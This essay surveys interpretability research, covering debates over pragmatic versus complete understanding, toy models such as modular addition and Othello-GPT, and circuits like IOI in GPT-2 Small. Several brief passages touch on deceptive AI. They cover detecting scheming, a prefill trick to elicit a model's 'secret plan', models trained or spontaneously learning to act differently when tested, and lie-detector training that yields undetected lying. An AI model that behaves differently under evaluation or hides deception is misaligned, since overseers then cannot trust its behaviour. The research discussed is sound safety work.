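Gao (2025), in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, compares today's partial methods to debugging a program by printing a few values. Each printout reveals little, and the programmer can easily form a false picture. A proper debugger exposes wrong assumptions they didn't know they were making. Complete understanding would help most where different explanations fit the same behaviour, as when researchers want to know whether a model is scheming.

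Gao also expects advanced AI to look very different from current models. Someone who fixes software by changing settings until it works can't tell when the fix will fail. Knowing why it works makes a lasting fix more likely, or at least gives some warning. If this is right, a complete explanation of a small network could outlast a useful trick on a large one.

Gao wants regular feedback as much as DeepMind does, but from different measures:

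- **Feature quality.** Suppose a researcher says that a feature responds to mentions of rain. They use that description alone to predict how active the feature will be on each word, then put the predicted values into the model in place of the real ones. If the model performs as well as before, the description was probably right.
- **Circuit faithfulness.** The researcher replaces the activations that a proposed circuit treats as irrelevant. If the model still performs as well on the task, those parts really were unnecessary.

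Every existing technique scores zero on the strictest versions of these tests, so researchers use weaker versions and try to tighten them over time. Gao admits that this creates a bad incentive, because few people want to write a paper about a circuit that passes a harder test but may look no more impressive than an older circuit that passed an easier one.

Gao measures progress against a well-known 2022 circuit in GPT-2 Small, which left out the MLPs and contained more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels. Gao's team can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But the comparison is uneven, because the team trained new models to be easy to interpret, with most of their connections removed. Gao thinks the work could lead to a fully interpretable GPT-1, from which researchers would learn how to build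 an interpretable GPT-2, but also says that complete understanding may be impossible.

A commenter on the post doubted that the goal makes sense, because a large model absorbs more detail about the world than any human could hold in mind. Even to answer one question at a time, a person would need to show that nothing elsewhere in the network made the answer wrong, which again requires knowing the whole network. The aim might then be only to give more reliable answers than simpler methods can, which sounds much like DeepMind's aim. The commenter had once been more hopeful about achieving this, but networks often compensate when researchers remove a part, which makes experiments hard to interpret.

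*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* describes a more general form of this doubt, which is that as systems grow, faithful explanations of them may become too complicated to use.

Gao's post gives a partial answer, which is that researchers can make progress without an exact definition of the goal, as AI developers have done without an agreed definition of artificial general intelligence. Another commenter argued that practical methods will eventually stop working. If developers use a lie detector to decide how to change a model, they may end up with a model that lies without being detected. Someone who understood why the model lied could fix the cause instead. But this commenter would call research promising if it might lead somewhere in ten years, perhaps with a lot of help from AI. DeepMind agrees that complete understanding is worth some people's time, but wants them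 to prove its value on the same tasks as everyone else.

### Control without understanding

Yogesh argues in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* that DeepMind's approach judges work by how well it helps researchers understand a model and how well it changes what the model does, and that the second standard tends to displace the first. Working with a model's internals takes extra effort. If a project must still beat methods that ignore those internals, researchers will continue the projects that do, whether or not they explain anything.

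Yogesh's example is the natural language autoencoder, an Anthropic tool that trains Claude to translate activations into ordinary text. The translation may describe a thought that wasn't in the activations, and nobody can trace which part of the activations produced which phrase. The tool might still be useful, but it wouldn't explain how the model works.

The Sonnet 4.5 work gives this criticism some support. DeepMind itself says that the main result was an application, and that the researchers had only a very incomplete understanding of what was happening inside the model. The criticism is weaker when the task is to predict something new, but even a correct prediction can show little understanding. A student can correctly predict that a happiness vector will make GPT-2 Small write happier text without knowing how the model computes mood. A prediction is good evidence of understanding only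 if the student couldn't have made it from the vector's name.

### Discoveries without a foreseeable use

Some critics think DeepMind asks for usefulness too early. In 2023, Richard Ngo made this argument in a comment on Charbel-Raphaël's *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023). He wrote that nobody could have described the uses of electricity before anyone knew what it was. He considered interpretability the best hope for a principled understanding of deep learning, though he granted that too many junior researchers were probably choosing it.

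*In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) tells the story of Galileo, who built a telescope in 1609 and showed it to the Venetian Senate. The senators saw that it would be useful for spotting distant ships and doubled his salary. He had no practical reason to point it at the sky, but when he did, he found moons around Jupiter.

A reader objected that Galileo wasn't idly curious, because he had long been thinking about the great scientific questions of his day. Bau agreed and added to the essay that Galileo was interested in whether the Earth goes round the Sun. The revised story is more useful to someone choosing a project because it shows that Galileo, though he had no application in mind, had an important question and an instrument that could produce evidence about it. It is still subject to survivorship bias, since it describes a single success.

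Rohin Shah, whom the DeepMind team credits as an influence, replied to a similar comment on the team's post, writing that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work. The team thinks the field already has plenty of people doing undirected exploration, because many researchers enjoy it most.

### Do small models reveal anything about large ones?

The DeepMind team worries about the quirks of both tiny models and model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have some property, and doesn't recommend open-ended exploration in either. Gao expects small models to contain patterns that recur in larger ones. Induction heads are a famous example, but one example isn't enough to show how often this happens.

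A commenter on DeepMind's post defended model organisms because today's real models may also be a poor guide to future ones. For example, researchers can force a model to begin its answer with words such as "My secret plan is" and let it continue. This can work now, but a more capable model might notice. Researchers could train a model to know about the trick, then test whether the trick still works. One of the post's authors agreed that this was reasonable for testing something specific, but doubted that people would discover much by exploring such a model freely. The commenter mostly agreed, so the remaining disagreement is fairly narrow.

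Researchers could get better evidence by listing small-model findings before anyone has tested them on larger models. They could then test every finding on several large models and publish the failures as well as the successes. For model organisms, they could check whether the methods that work best on an artificial case also work best on a natural one. Awareness of testing would suit this comparison well because there are examples of both. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes training models to behave differently during tests, which is the artificial case, and Sonnet 4.5 recognised tests without anyone intending to teach it to, which is the natural one.

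### Must feedback come within weeks?

These researchers all see value in feedback. DeepMind looks for signs of progress within about two weeks, Lindsey will explore for a month or two, and Gao accepts measures of how complete an explanation is, even if the explanation has no use yet.

An invented example shows what the choice depends on. A newcomer has 12 weeks and can try six ideas for two weeks each, or two ideas for six weeks each. Suppose that each idea has a 20% chance of producing a small result in the first two weeks, and a further 20% chance of producing a larger one by week six. A small result is worth 1 and a larger one is worth *v*:

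- six short attempts: 6 × 0.2 × 1 = 1.2
- two long attempts: 2 × (0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × *v*) = 0.4 + 0.4*v*

The longer attempts are better on average only if *v* is greater than 2. Critics who stress rare breakthroughs are in effect claiming that *v* is very large. DeepMind could reply that most ideas that have produced nothing after two weeks have much less than a 20% chance of producing something later. Nobody knows the actual values. The team's months with SAEs show that people can improve a score without learning much, but this evidence is one team's recollection of working with one method.

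A training programme could find out by taking every project that had stalled after two weeks, letting a random half continue for another month, and having the rest start something new. After a year, outside researchers who didn't know which projects had continued could compare the results. Even a simple record of when each successful project first showed signs of working would help.

### Does advice for an established team suit a beginner?

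DeepMind's researchers know that they have more computing power than most people and access to the company's own models. They still think their approach suits outsiders, partly because simple methods need few resources. This is plausible for prompting and steering. Choosing a North Star is harder because it requires a view on how AI might become dangerous and which problems matter most, and few people have a well-founded one in their first month. A beginner can borrow a goal and a task from a mentor, but then gets less practice at choosing them.

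The team's call for more practical work is also a claim about the field as a whole. Even if too many people do basic science, it could still suit a particular student, who also has to learn from a first project. A student might learn more about careful experiments from a small circuit than from a messy investigation of a large model. Gao says a day's work is often enough to fully understand one of his team's new circuits.

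A fair test of which approach best leads to general understanding would randomly assign newcomers to a borrowed proxy task, open exploration or a small circuit, with the same mentors and amount of time. It would measure how many of their findings held on other models and how well they chose their next project. Comparing the careers of people who chose different approaches wouldn't settle the question, because confident or well-connected newcomers may prefer some approaches to others. A single mentor with six students could run only a very small version of the test, but several mentors could combine their results.

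## Early projects on small models trained on artificial tasks

In two early projects, researchers investigated how a one-layer transformer adds two numbers and whether a transformer trained only on lists of Othello moves keeps track of the board. In the more than three years since, other researchers have tested both answers on new networks, including large language models, so we can see which parts held up. But both projects became famous, so we can't use them to judge how often similar projects succeed.

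### How a small transformer adds

Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock. If the clock has 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112, then 50 + 80 = 130 wraps around to 17. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. The model soon memorised these but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the rest rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump in accuracy "grokking".

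Nanda worked out the algorithm from the model's weights:

1. The model turns *a* and *b* into waves, meaning values such as cos(2π*ka*/113) and sin(2π*ka*/113). It relies on five frequencies: *k* = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.
2. The attention heads and the MLP combine these into waves for *a* + *b*, using identities such as cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*.
3. For every possible answer *c*, the model adds up one term per frequency:

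score(*c*) = sum over *k* of cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113)

The real model gives some terms more weight than others, but equal weights are enough to see why it works. With *a* = 50 and *b* = 80, the answer *c* = 17 makes *a* + *b* − *c* equal to 113. Every term is then cos(2π*k*), which is 1 because *k* is a whole number, so the score reaches its maximum of 5. Wrong answers score lower:

| Answer *c* | *k* = 14 | *k* = 35 | *k* = 41 | *k* = 42 | *k* = 52 | Total |
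|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 18 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 25 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |

The first frequency alone could hardly separate 17 from 25, which scores 0.998 on it. The model needs several frequencies so that when two numbers nearly tie on one, the others separate them.

The evidence for this explanation is unusually strong. A weighted sum of the five terms accounts for 95% of the variation in the model's scores. Deleting the five frequencies reduced performance to chance, while deleting all the others improved it slightly.

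The researchers also used the explanation to learn something new about grokking. They deleted the same frequencies at earlier points in training and found that the model built its algorithm gradually, between about the 1,400th and 9,400th pass, while its performance on unseen sums hardly changed. Performance then jumped suddenly as a training penalty on large weights removed the memorised answers. But the researchers couldn't predict when the jump would happen, and their measurements apply only to this kind of task.

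Nanda wasn't a typical beginner. He credits mentoring at Anthropic from Chris Olah and others, "without which this investigation would never have happened", and his co-author Tom Lieberum had built the minimal version of the task and noticed the waves. *Grokking on modular addition*, a page of published training runs, reports that the training run now takes about 21 minutes on one GPU, which makes repeating it an excellent exercise for a newcomer.

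### Several explanations for one task

Bilal Chughtai, who later co-led the 2025 review of open problems, was among the first to ask whether the explanation was a special case. In *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), he and his colleagues moved from addition to other groups. A group is a set of operations that combine in a consistent way, such as the 120 ways to shuffle five cards. They proposed a general algorithm in which matrices replace the waves, and found that small networks consistently learned it, although the matrices each network used and the order in which it learned them seemed arbitrary.

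Dashiell Stander and colleagues then studied networks trained on the same kind of shuffling and argued for a different explanation, in which the network sorts shuffles into sets, such as all the shuffles that move the third card to the top. If the first shuffle does this and the second moves the top card to the bottom, the combined shuffle must move the third card to the bottom. Enough facts of this kind identify the combined shuffle. Both teams had supported their explanations with experiments on the networks' internals. So when a beginner deletes parts of a network and gets the predicted results, that rules out some other explanations, but one that hasn't been ruled out may still be correct.

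Even plain modular addition has more than one solution. Ziqian Zhong and colleagues named Nanda's algorithm the "clock" and found that some transformers use another, which they called the "pizza". Both place *a* and *b* as points on a circle. A clock model adds the two angles, while a pizza model averages the two points to get their midpoint. If the angles are *x* and *y*, this midpoint lies in the direction (*x* + *y*)/2, or directly opposite, at a distance of |cos((*x* − *y*)/2)| from the centre.

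Researchers can tell the two algorithms apart by checking whether the distance between the inputs affects the strength of the signal. When *a* and *b* lie on opposite sides of the circle, their midpoint is the centre, which has no direction, and the circle's frequency therefore contributes nothing to a pizza model's answer. In a clock model, the strength of the signal doesn't depend on that distance. Zhong's team found that small changes to the training settings could switch a network from one algorithm to the other.

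*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) treats the clock and pizza algorithms as versions of a single method, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem lets someone identify a number from its remainders. For example, the only number below 15 that leaves 2 when divided by 3 and 4 when divided by 5 is 14. In one pizza network trained to add on a 59-hour clock, a neuron that responds to a number also responds to numbers four higher or lower, so it roughly tracks the remainder after division by 4. Neurons in clock networks respond in much the same pattern.

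Whether two networks "use the same algorithm" therefore depends on the level of detail at which the researcher compares them. A newcomer who claims that a finding is universal should specify whether they mean the individual neurons, the geometry or the overall plan.

Researchers were still reusing Nanda's analysis in 2026. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports similar waves in an image-generating model trained to add. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) applies the same analysis to an artificial version of learning across languages, and *Assign and Add* (2026) applies it to sums that contain variables. Google's PAIR research group describes modular addition as "the fruit fly of grokking". Judged by reuse, the project clearly succeeded, although much of this reuse has been on other toy models.

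### Do language models add this way?

The best evidence that the finding carried over to language models comes from *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025). The researchers studied how three models with six to eight billion parameters, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, add numbers below 100. All three represent a number by its position on four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers, and on a straight line that tracks its size. The researchers called this shape a helix.

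To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, researchers replaced its activations for a number with the nearest helix and measured how much of the right answer this restored. The helix recovered 7.21 units, compared with 8.34 for the real activations and 6.13 for a strong baseline, a standard statistical compression with the same number of dimensions. On three other tasks, including multiplying by 1.5, the helix did worse than the baseline.

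Kantamneni and Tegmark concluded that the models use a form of the clock algorithm. But they couldn't isolate the step central to that claim, in which the helices for *a* and *b* are combined into one for *a* + *b*. The helix for the answer also mattered less in Llama than in the other two models.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, had looked at two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with two versions of Llama 3, and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They found a "bag of heuristics", many neurons that each follow a simple rule and slightly raise the scores of suitable answers. One neuron, for instance, responds to subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180. In Llama 3 8B, they matched 91% of the most important neurons to such a rule. Disabling the neurons for a single rule cut accuracy on the relevant problems by 29 percentage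 points on average, from about 95%.

The two findings are less opposed than their titles suggest. One of Nikankin and colleagues' rules is that the first number is even, and the activation of a neuron that follows this rule is also a wave that repeats every two numbers. Other rules, such as the one about results between 150 and 180, concern rough size, which the helix captures with its straight line and its widest circle. The disagreement is over whether one compact calculation combines these parts. Nikankin and colleagues also chose their categories of rule by eye, and admit that doing so may impose people's own ideas on a model.

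Anthropic's 2025 account of Claude 3.5 Haiku, published on its Transformer Circuits Thread, describes how the model adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths. One estimates that the sum is near 92. The other finds the last digit using a feature that acts like an entry in a memorised table, in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they give 95. When asked how it had done this, Claude described carrying the one, as children learn at school.

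The same table entry was also active in a context far from arithmetic, a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding the volume number to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume, gives the year of publication, 1995. When the researchers swapped in the entry for two numbers ending in 9, the model predicted 1998. The explanation correctly predicts this result, so it applies well beyond the prompt it came from.

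*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, May 2026) tested the toy result more directly. It found that Llama 3.1 8B works out the month six months after August by treating August as 8, adding 6 to get 14, and only later converting 14 to February. Someone who knew the 2023 work might expect the model to go round a 12-hour clock instead, because language models place the months on a circle. The waves are present, but they have periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit ordinary decimal addition.

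Feucht and colleagues checked this by copying activations from the month question into an unrelated sum, which usually made the model answer 14 or, oddly, 114. They traced the addition to 28 neurons in one layer. Disabling these cut accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while disabling all the other neurons of that kind in the layer cut it only to 86%. They studied only one model, and they had to make the waves ten times stronger than normal to steer its answer.

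Periodic patterns alone are weak evidence of an algorithm. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, found the same patterns in every system they examined, and even in a plain count of how often each number appears in the training text. An LSTM, an older kind of network, had a stronger pattern repeating every ten numbers than a transformer trained on the same data, yet a linear probe couldn't recover a number's last digit from the LSTM. Fu and colleagues count Nanda's 2023 paper among those that read too much into such patterns. That seems harsh, because Nanda and his co-authors called the patterns only suggestive and then tested them by deleting frequencies. The warning is fair for a beginner who finds spikes in a spectrum and does no further tests.

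The idea of looking for waves carried over, as did a set of tools for finding them, but the specific circuit didn't. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, which summarizes the company's Llama study, credits earlier work on number representations, including Nanda's and Zhong's, and adds that the team wouldn't have found the mechanism without knowing that language models represent numbers with waves.

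This record mostly supports Nanda's later view that newcomers should no longer start projects of this kind. More study of a toy adder would not have revealed that Llama computes 14 before answering February. A better project now is to test a toy model's prediction on an open language model, where a failed prediction is also informative. Feucht and colleagues left some obvious questions for such a project, including how the model turns 14 into February and how it answers questions that count backwards, such as which month is four months before July.

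### Othello-GPT and the board

In Othello, players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board, and a legal move must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves, without giving it the rules or any description of the board.

Li's team then trained probes to read the colour of each square from the model's activations. Nonlinear probes, which are small networks, were right 88–98% of the time, compared with 76–79% for linear ones. When the team edited the activations to change a disc, the model predicted moves that were legal on the edited board. This was good evidence that the model used a representation of the board. But a nonlinear probe can compute some of the board state itself, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes, so it was unclear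 how the model stored the board.

Nanda resolved this by changing the labels. He asked the probe whether a disc belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("theirs"), and linear probes then worked almost perfectly. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) repeats the comparison on the original model:

| Labels | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Black, white or empty | 74.5% | 89.2% |
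| Mine, theirs or empty | 98.6% | 98.5% |

The gap arises because working out a disc's colour from "mine" and "theirs" takes multiplication, and a linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of activations. Suppose "mine" means the disc belongs to the player about to move. If "mine" is +1 and "theirs" is −1, and the turn is +1 for Black and −1 for White, then the disc is black exactly when the product of the two numbers is +1. The model makes predictions for both players in turn, and "mine" and "theirs" let it apply the same rules to each.

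This is a good example of a productive extension of someone else's paper. Nanda kept the model and the basic method but questioned an assumption that had seemed too obvious to state, and found a simpler answer than the original paper had.

In 2024 Adam Karvonen, Can Rager and two colleagues found that Othello-GPT relies on many separate local rules. One such rule might be that C4 is a legal move if it is empty, D4 holds an opponent's piece and E4 holds one of the player's own. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes an automated search for neurons that follow such rules. The model does represent the board, since editing that representation changes its moves, but it does not contain a compact program for playing Othello.

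The claim that a model trained on Othello learns the board has held up best across different models. It holds even for a transformer with one layer and one attention head. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game, including versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen, and concluded that all of them learned the board's layout. But the task was Othello in every case, so the result doesn't establish that a chatbot has a comparable picture of the world when it answers questions about, say, a company's finances.

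Nanda's point about labels has arguably had more influence than the finding itself. A probe may fail because the researcher chose the wrong variable, even though the information is there. Feucht and colleagues had this problem with months. They couldn't reliably find a circle for the answer month in the layer where Llama does the addition, but probes for ordinary decimal numbers worked. Rager worked on both projects, so at least one researcher had experience with Othello-GPT before contributing to a discovery about a real language model.

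### Small models people still want to understand

New toy problems continue to appear, and they vary widely in ambition. *Max of List* (2026), a puzzle from David Bau's lab, is a sensible scale for a throwaway project. It gave entrants two transformers that find the largest number in a list. The easier one has a single attention layer and handles the numbers 0 to 9. The harder one handles numbers up to 99 and reads each as two separate digits, which it must first combine. Entrants had until the end of April to submit a notebook that clearly explained the algorithms, with plots to support each claim.

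An earlier challenge shows that the correct rule for a toy task may not describe what the network does. In 2023 Stephen Casper trained a transformer on inputs labelled by a secret rule and asked people to recover the rule. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn, who worked on the challenge at a hackathon, explained in *Solving the mechanistic interpretability challenges* how the network chose its labels. They argued that nobody could recover the rule, because the network had never learned it. Casper marked the problem as solved with an asterisk, according to *Thoughts about the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenge #2 (EIS VII #2)*.

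The most demanding proposal is *AlgZoo*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of explaining neural networks. The January 2026 collection contains models with 8 to 1,408 parameters. One family finds the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. The largest model that ARC thinks it more or less understands has 32 parameters. ARC has also tried to understand a 432-parameter model, but substantial work on it has not succeeded.

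ARC sets a much stricter standard than most researchers do. It wants an explanation to yield an estimate of the model's accuracy by reasoning from the weights, without running the model on examples. One way to judge the estimate is to compare it with random sampling. The 432-parameter model is right 95.3% of the time, so testing it on 1,000 random sequences will typically give an accuracy that is off by about √(0.953 × 0.047 / 1,000), or 0.7 percentage points. A good explanation should give an estimate at least that accurate with the same amount of computation.

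ARC understood a ten-parameter model well enough to calculate its error rate. The model compares two numbers, and its output follows a different simple formula in each of six input regions. In four of these, the formula always gives the right answer. In the other two, the model weighs the two numbers almost equally, to within about one part in 2,048, so it makes mistakes only when the numbers are nearly the same. This gives an error rate of about one in 2π × 2,048, or roughly one in 13,000. The measured rate is very close, and confirming it by sampling would take tens of thousands of examples.

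ARC also tests for full understanding with what it calls surprise accounting. This adds up, in bits, the lucky-looking facts about the weights that the explanation requires checking and any surprise left over in the result. The total for the ten-parameter model is about 40 bits. ARC thinks this plausibly matches how much training had to select the weights, which would mean nothing important remains unexplained.

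For the 432-parameter model, ARC identified several neurons that track the largest number seen so far, or the largest with one position left out. Its researchers used this idea to build a somewhat bigger model by hand that is right 99% of the time. ARC doesn't claim success at this point, as most accounts of a circuit would, because 11 of the 16 neurons remain mostly unexplained and the partial account gives no good estimate of the trained model's accuracy. One reader of the post later found a simple formula that closely fits the activity of four neurons, but the formula doesn't estimate the model's accuracy either.

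ARC hopes the collection will either help the field reach a point where models with a few hundred parameters are easy to understand, or show how far away that point is. It argues that fully understanding a large language model probably has to wait until then, because large models can easily do these tasks too. ARC regards its neuron-by-neuron analysis as a warm-up for an automatic method, though it says that method might not count as interpretability. ARC would call it a major research breakthrough to match random sampling on most of the collection's larger models, including the one with 432 parameters.

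## Early projects on circuits in small language models

GPT-2 Small finishes the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Mary is the indirect object, so researchers call the task indirect object identification, or IOI. A team at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, traced the attention heads that produce this answer. Several members of the team were new to the field. Their paper, *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022), described the work as the largest attempt so far to reverse-engineer a natural behaviour of a language model from start to finish. GPT-2 Small had learned from ordinary text, unlike the networks trained only to add numbers or play Othello.

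### How the model gets to "Mary"

A simple rule gives the right answer: list the names so far (Mary, John, John), cross out any that appear twice, and say the remaining name. The team found attention heads that carry out something close to this rule.

1. At the second "John", duplicate token heads attend to the first "John" and record where it is. Induction heads get the same information by a longer route. A previous token head has already copied "John" into the position of the next word, "went", and the induction heads find it there.
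2. At the final word, "to", S-inhibition heads (the S stands for subject) pick up this record from the second "John". Their output makes the heads in the next step attend less to John.
3. Name mover heads, also at "to", attend to the earlier names and copy whatever they attend to. With John suppressed, this is mostly Mary.

These steps use 16 of the model's 144 heads: seven duplicate token or induction heads, two previous token heads, four S-inhibition heads and three name movers. The circuit's other ten heads were more surprising. Two negative name movers lower the score of the name they attend to, which works against the right answer. Eight backup name movers don't normally supply the answer, but when the researchers removed all three name movers, these heads supplied it instead, and performance fell by only 5%.

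The team worked backwards from the output with path patching, a form of activation patching that changes only what one component passes to another. They first found the heads that directly affect the choice of name, then the heads that affect those, and so on back to the start of the sentence.

### Was the circuit complete?

The team measured performance by the gap between the model's raw scores for the two names. The gap averaged 3.56 in the full model, which made "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John". They then replaced the activations of every head outside the circuit with averages from sentences containing three different names, none repeated. The gap shrank to 3.10, or 87% of its original size, a percentage researchers call the circuit's faithfulness.

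A faithful circuit can still be missing parts. Suppose a model contains two copies of a mechanism, and either is enough by itself. A researcher who finds only one copy will get a perfect faithfulness score. Wang and colleagues therefore added a test of completeness, in which they removed the same set of heads, *K*, from both the circuit and the full model:

incompleteness = |gap in the circuit without *K* − gap in the full model without *K*|

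If *K* is the copy that the researcher found, removing it leaves nothing in the circuit, but the full model still works, so the difference in performance is large.

A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million possible sets, too many to try them all, so Wang and colleagues tested random sets and then each type of head. They found only small differences between the circuit and the full model. They also searched for the sets that made the difference as large as possible, and it reached 3.09, nearly the size of the full model's gap. They reported that the circuit failed this hardest version of the test. The researchers couldn't explain the sets responsible, which mixed several types of head.

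The circuit also suggested that if GPT-2 Small relies on detecting the repeated name, repeating both names should cause mistakes. The team inserted "Mary had a good day" into the middle of such prompts, and the model ranked John above Mary 23% of the time, up from less than 1%. They conceded that someone could have thought of this trick without knowing the circuit.

### One more task, one more circuit

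Other newcomers soon applied the same approach to new tasks. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) examines how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as one about a war that began in 1732 and ended in a year starting with "17". The model prefers endings above 32 because attention heads carry the 32 to the end of the unfinished sentence, where four MLPs raise the probability of later years. This circuit kept 89.5% of the original performance when the rest of the model received a sentence with the year 1701 instead. Hanna and Liu did this work in REMIX, a Redwood programme, and Variengien during an internship.

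Heimersheim and Janiak (2023) worked on *A circuit for Python docstrings in a 4-layer attention-only transformer* under Nanda at MATS, starting from his list of open problems. A docstring is a description written inside a function, often listing the function's inputs in order, and a small model can predict which input comes next. Eight attention heads got this right 42% of the time on a harder version of the task, compared with 56% for the full model and 17% for chance. Adding three more heads raised the score to 58%, slightly above the full model's, but removing two heads from the full model raised its score to 72%. A circuit can therefore match the model's score even when the two work differently.

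A smaller project, *We Discovered An Neuron*, was a hackathon entry about how GPT-2 Large chooses between "a" and "an", which depends on a word the model hasn't generated yet. It patched each neuron in turn and found a single MLP neuron that is largely responsible for predicting "an". This is a neat result for a weekend, but it doesn't explain how the model predicts that the following word will start with a vowel.

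All three findings may well be correct, but none of these circuits changed how researchers thought about language models in general. The greater-than finding has the best evidence of generalizing, because Hanna and colleagues found related prompts that activate the same circuit. In December 2024, two years after the IOI paper, Tan wrote that IOI was still the most interesting circuit anyone had found.

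The projects had other benefits. Hanna went on to develop an automated method for finding circuits, which researchers were still using in 2026. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) uses it to study how models represent whether something is alive, looking for the smallest circuit that is at least 85% faithful. The study again focuses on one concept, but it covers four models from the start, so readers can see whether the results differ between models.

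### What does a component do everywhere?

The IOI team had guessed that the negative name movers hedge the model's predictions, reducing its loss when it is wrong. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studied what one of these two heads does across all kinds of text. For example, given "All's fair in love and", the model's earlier layers predict "love" again because the word has just appeared. The head attends back to "love" and lowers that word's score, which leaves more probability for "war".

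To see how much of the head's work this explains, the researchers deleted everything it does except copy suppression. They compared the resulting change in the model's predictions with the change from deleting the head's entire direct contribution:

share explained = 1 − (change when only copy suppression remains ÷ change when nothing remains)

The answer was 76.9%, averaged over a large sample of web text. The researchers still couldn't say exactly when the head acts or how strongly.

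Copy suppression also helped to explain why the IOI circuit still works after researchers remove its name movers. Without the name movers, the negative heads no longer have a strong prediction of "Mary" to suppress, so they stop suppressing it. The two negative heads account for 39% of the model's compensation in this setting. The study of one odd head therefore explained part of a problem that affects any experiment in which researchers delete components.

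In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) looked for a component that recurs across models. A successor head turns "Monday" into "Tuesday", "January" into "February" and "1" into "2". The researchers found such heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters. In the inputs to the head they studied most closely, items share a feature if their positions in their sequences end in the same digit, as with "2", "32" and "February". A probe trained only on numerals correctly predicted this digit for 94 of 102 items from other sequences, such as days and months.

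Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, asked whether the IOI heads do anything besides IOI. They first found the same circuit in GPT-2 Medium, a larger model. They then gave that model lists of coloured objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asked for the colour of one of them. Of the 32 most important heads for this task, 25 (78%) were also among the most important for IOI. The greater-than circuit shares almost nothing with the IOI circuit, so this kind of overlap isn't automatic.

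GPT-2 Medium answered only 49.6% of the colour questions correctly. Four heads that help with IOI were active but gave no useful signal here. Adjusting them to behave as they do in IOI raised accuracy to 93.7%, and the later heads changed as expected from the IOI circuit. The experiment was only a proof of concept, but it is strong evidence that these heads form a reusable mechanism for choosing between items in a list.

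These three projects tested falsifiable claims about much more than one kind of sentence. McDougall and colleagues would have been wrong if the head did something different on news articles, and Gould and colleagues would have been wrong if successor heads appeared only in GPT-2. Two of the projects also started from specific gaps in the IOI work, one from its unexplained negative heads and the other from doubt about whether its circuit mattered for any other task.

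This is a pattern in a few well-known successes, and people who tried and failed to find a head's general role had less reason to publish. Even for the name mover heads, researchers noted in 2024 that nobody had yet described what they do across all text. Arthur Conmy co-wrote the IOI, copy suppression and successor head papers, so experience and supervision may explain these successes as much as the choice of question does.

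### The same circuit, measured again

The 87% faithfulness score depended heavily on how the team had switched off the rest of the model. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, kept the IOI circuit fixed and varied the test. They replaced either whole heads or only the connections between them, took the replacement values from an average or from another single sentence, and did so at every word or only at some. Depending on the combination, scores ranged from below 0% to above 100%.

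A circuit's score even depends on whether averaging comes before or after division. In an invented example, the full model's gaps on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives a perfect 100%. But dividing prompt by prompt gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Wang and colleagues divided the averages. When Miller and colleagues looked at individual prompts, they found a wide spread, including a few scores in the tens of thousands of percent.

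The choice of ablation method partly defines the task, so one method is not necessarily right in every case. When a model must complete a sentence with "Mary" or "John", setting the outputs of attention heads outside the circuit to zero also removes the information that a name should come next, so the circuit has to supply it. Replacing those outputs with their averages keeps that information and tests only the choice between the two names. A beginner who reports a faithfulness score should therefore explain which of these they wanted to test.

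Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, went back to sentences that repeat both names. The three-step rule can't solve these, because it crosses out everyone. Yet GPT-2 Small still preferred the right name about 89% of the time when Mary appeared twice, and the circuit did even better than the full model:

| Times Mary appears | Gap in the full model | Gap in the circuit | Faithfulness |
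|---|---|---|---|
| Once (original task) | 3.48 | 3.12 | 90% |
| Twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 129% |
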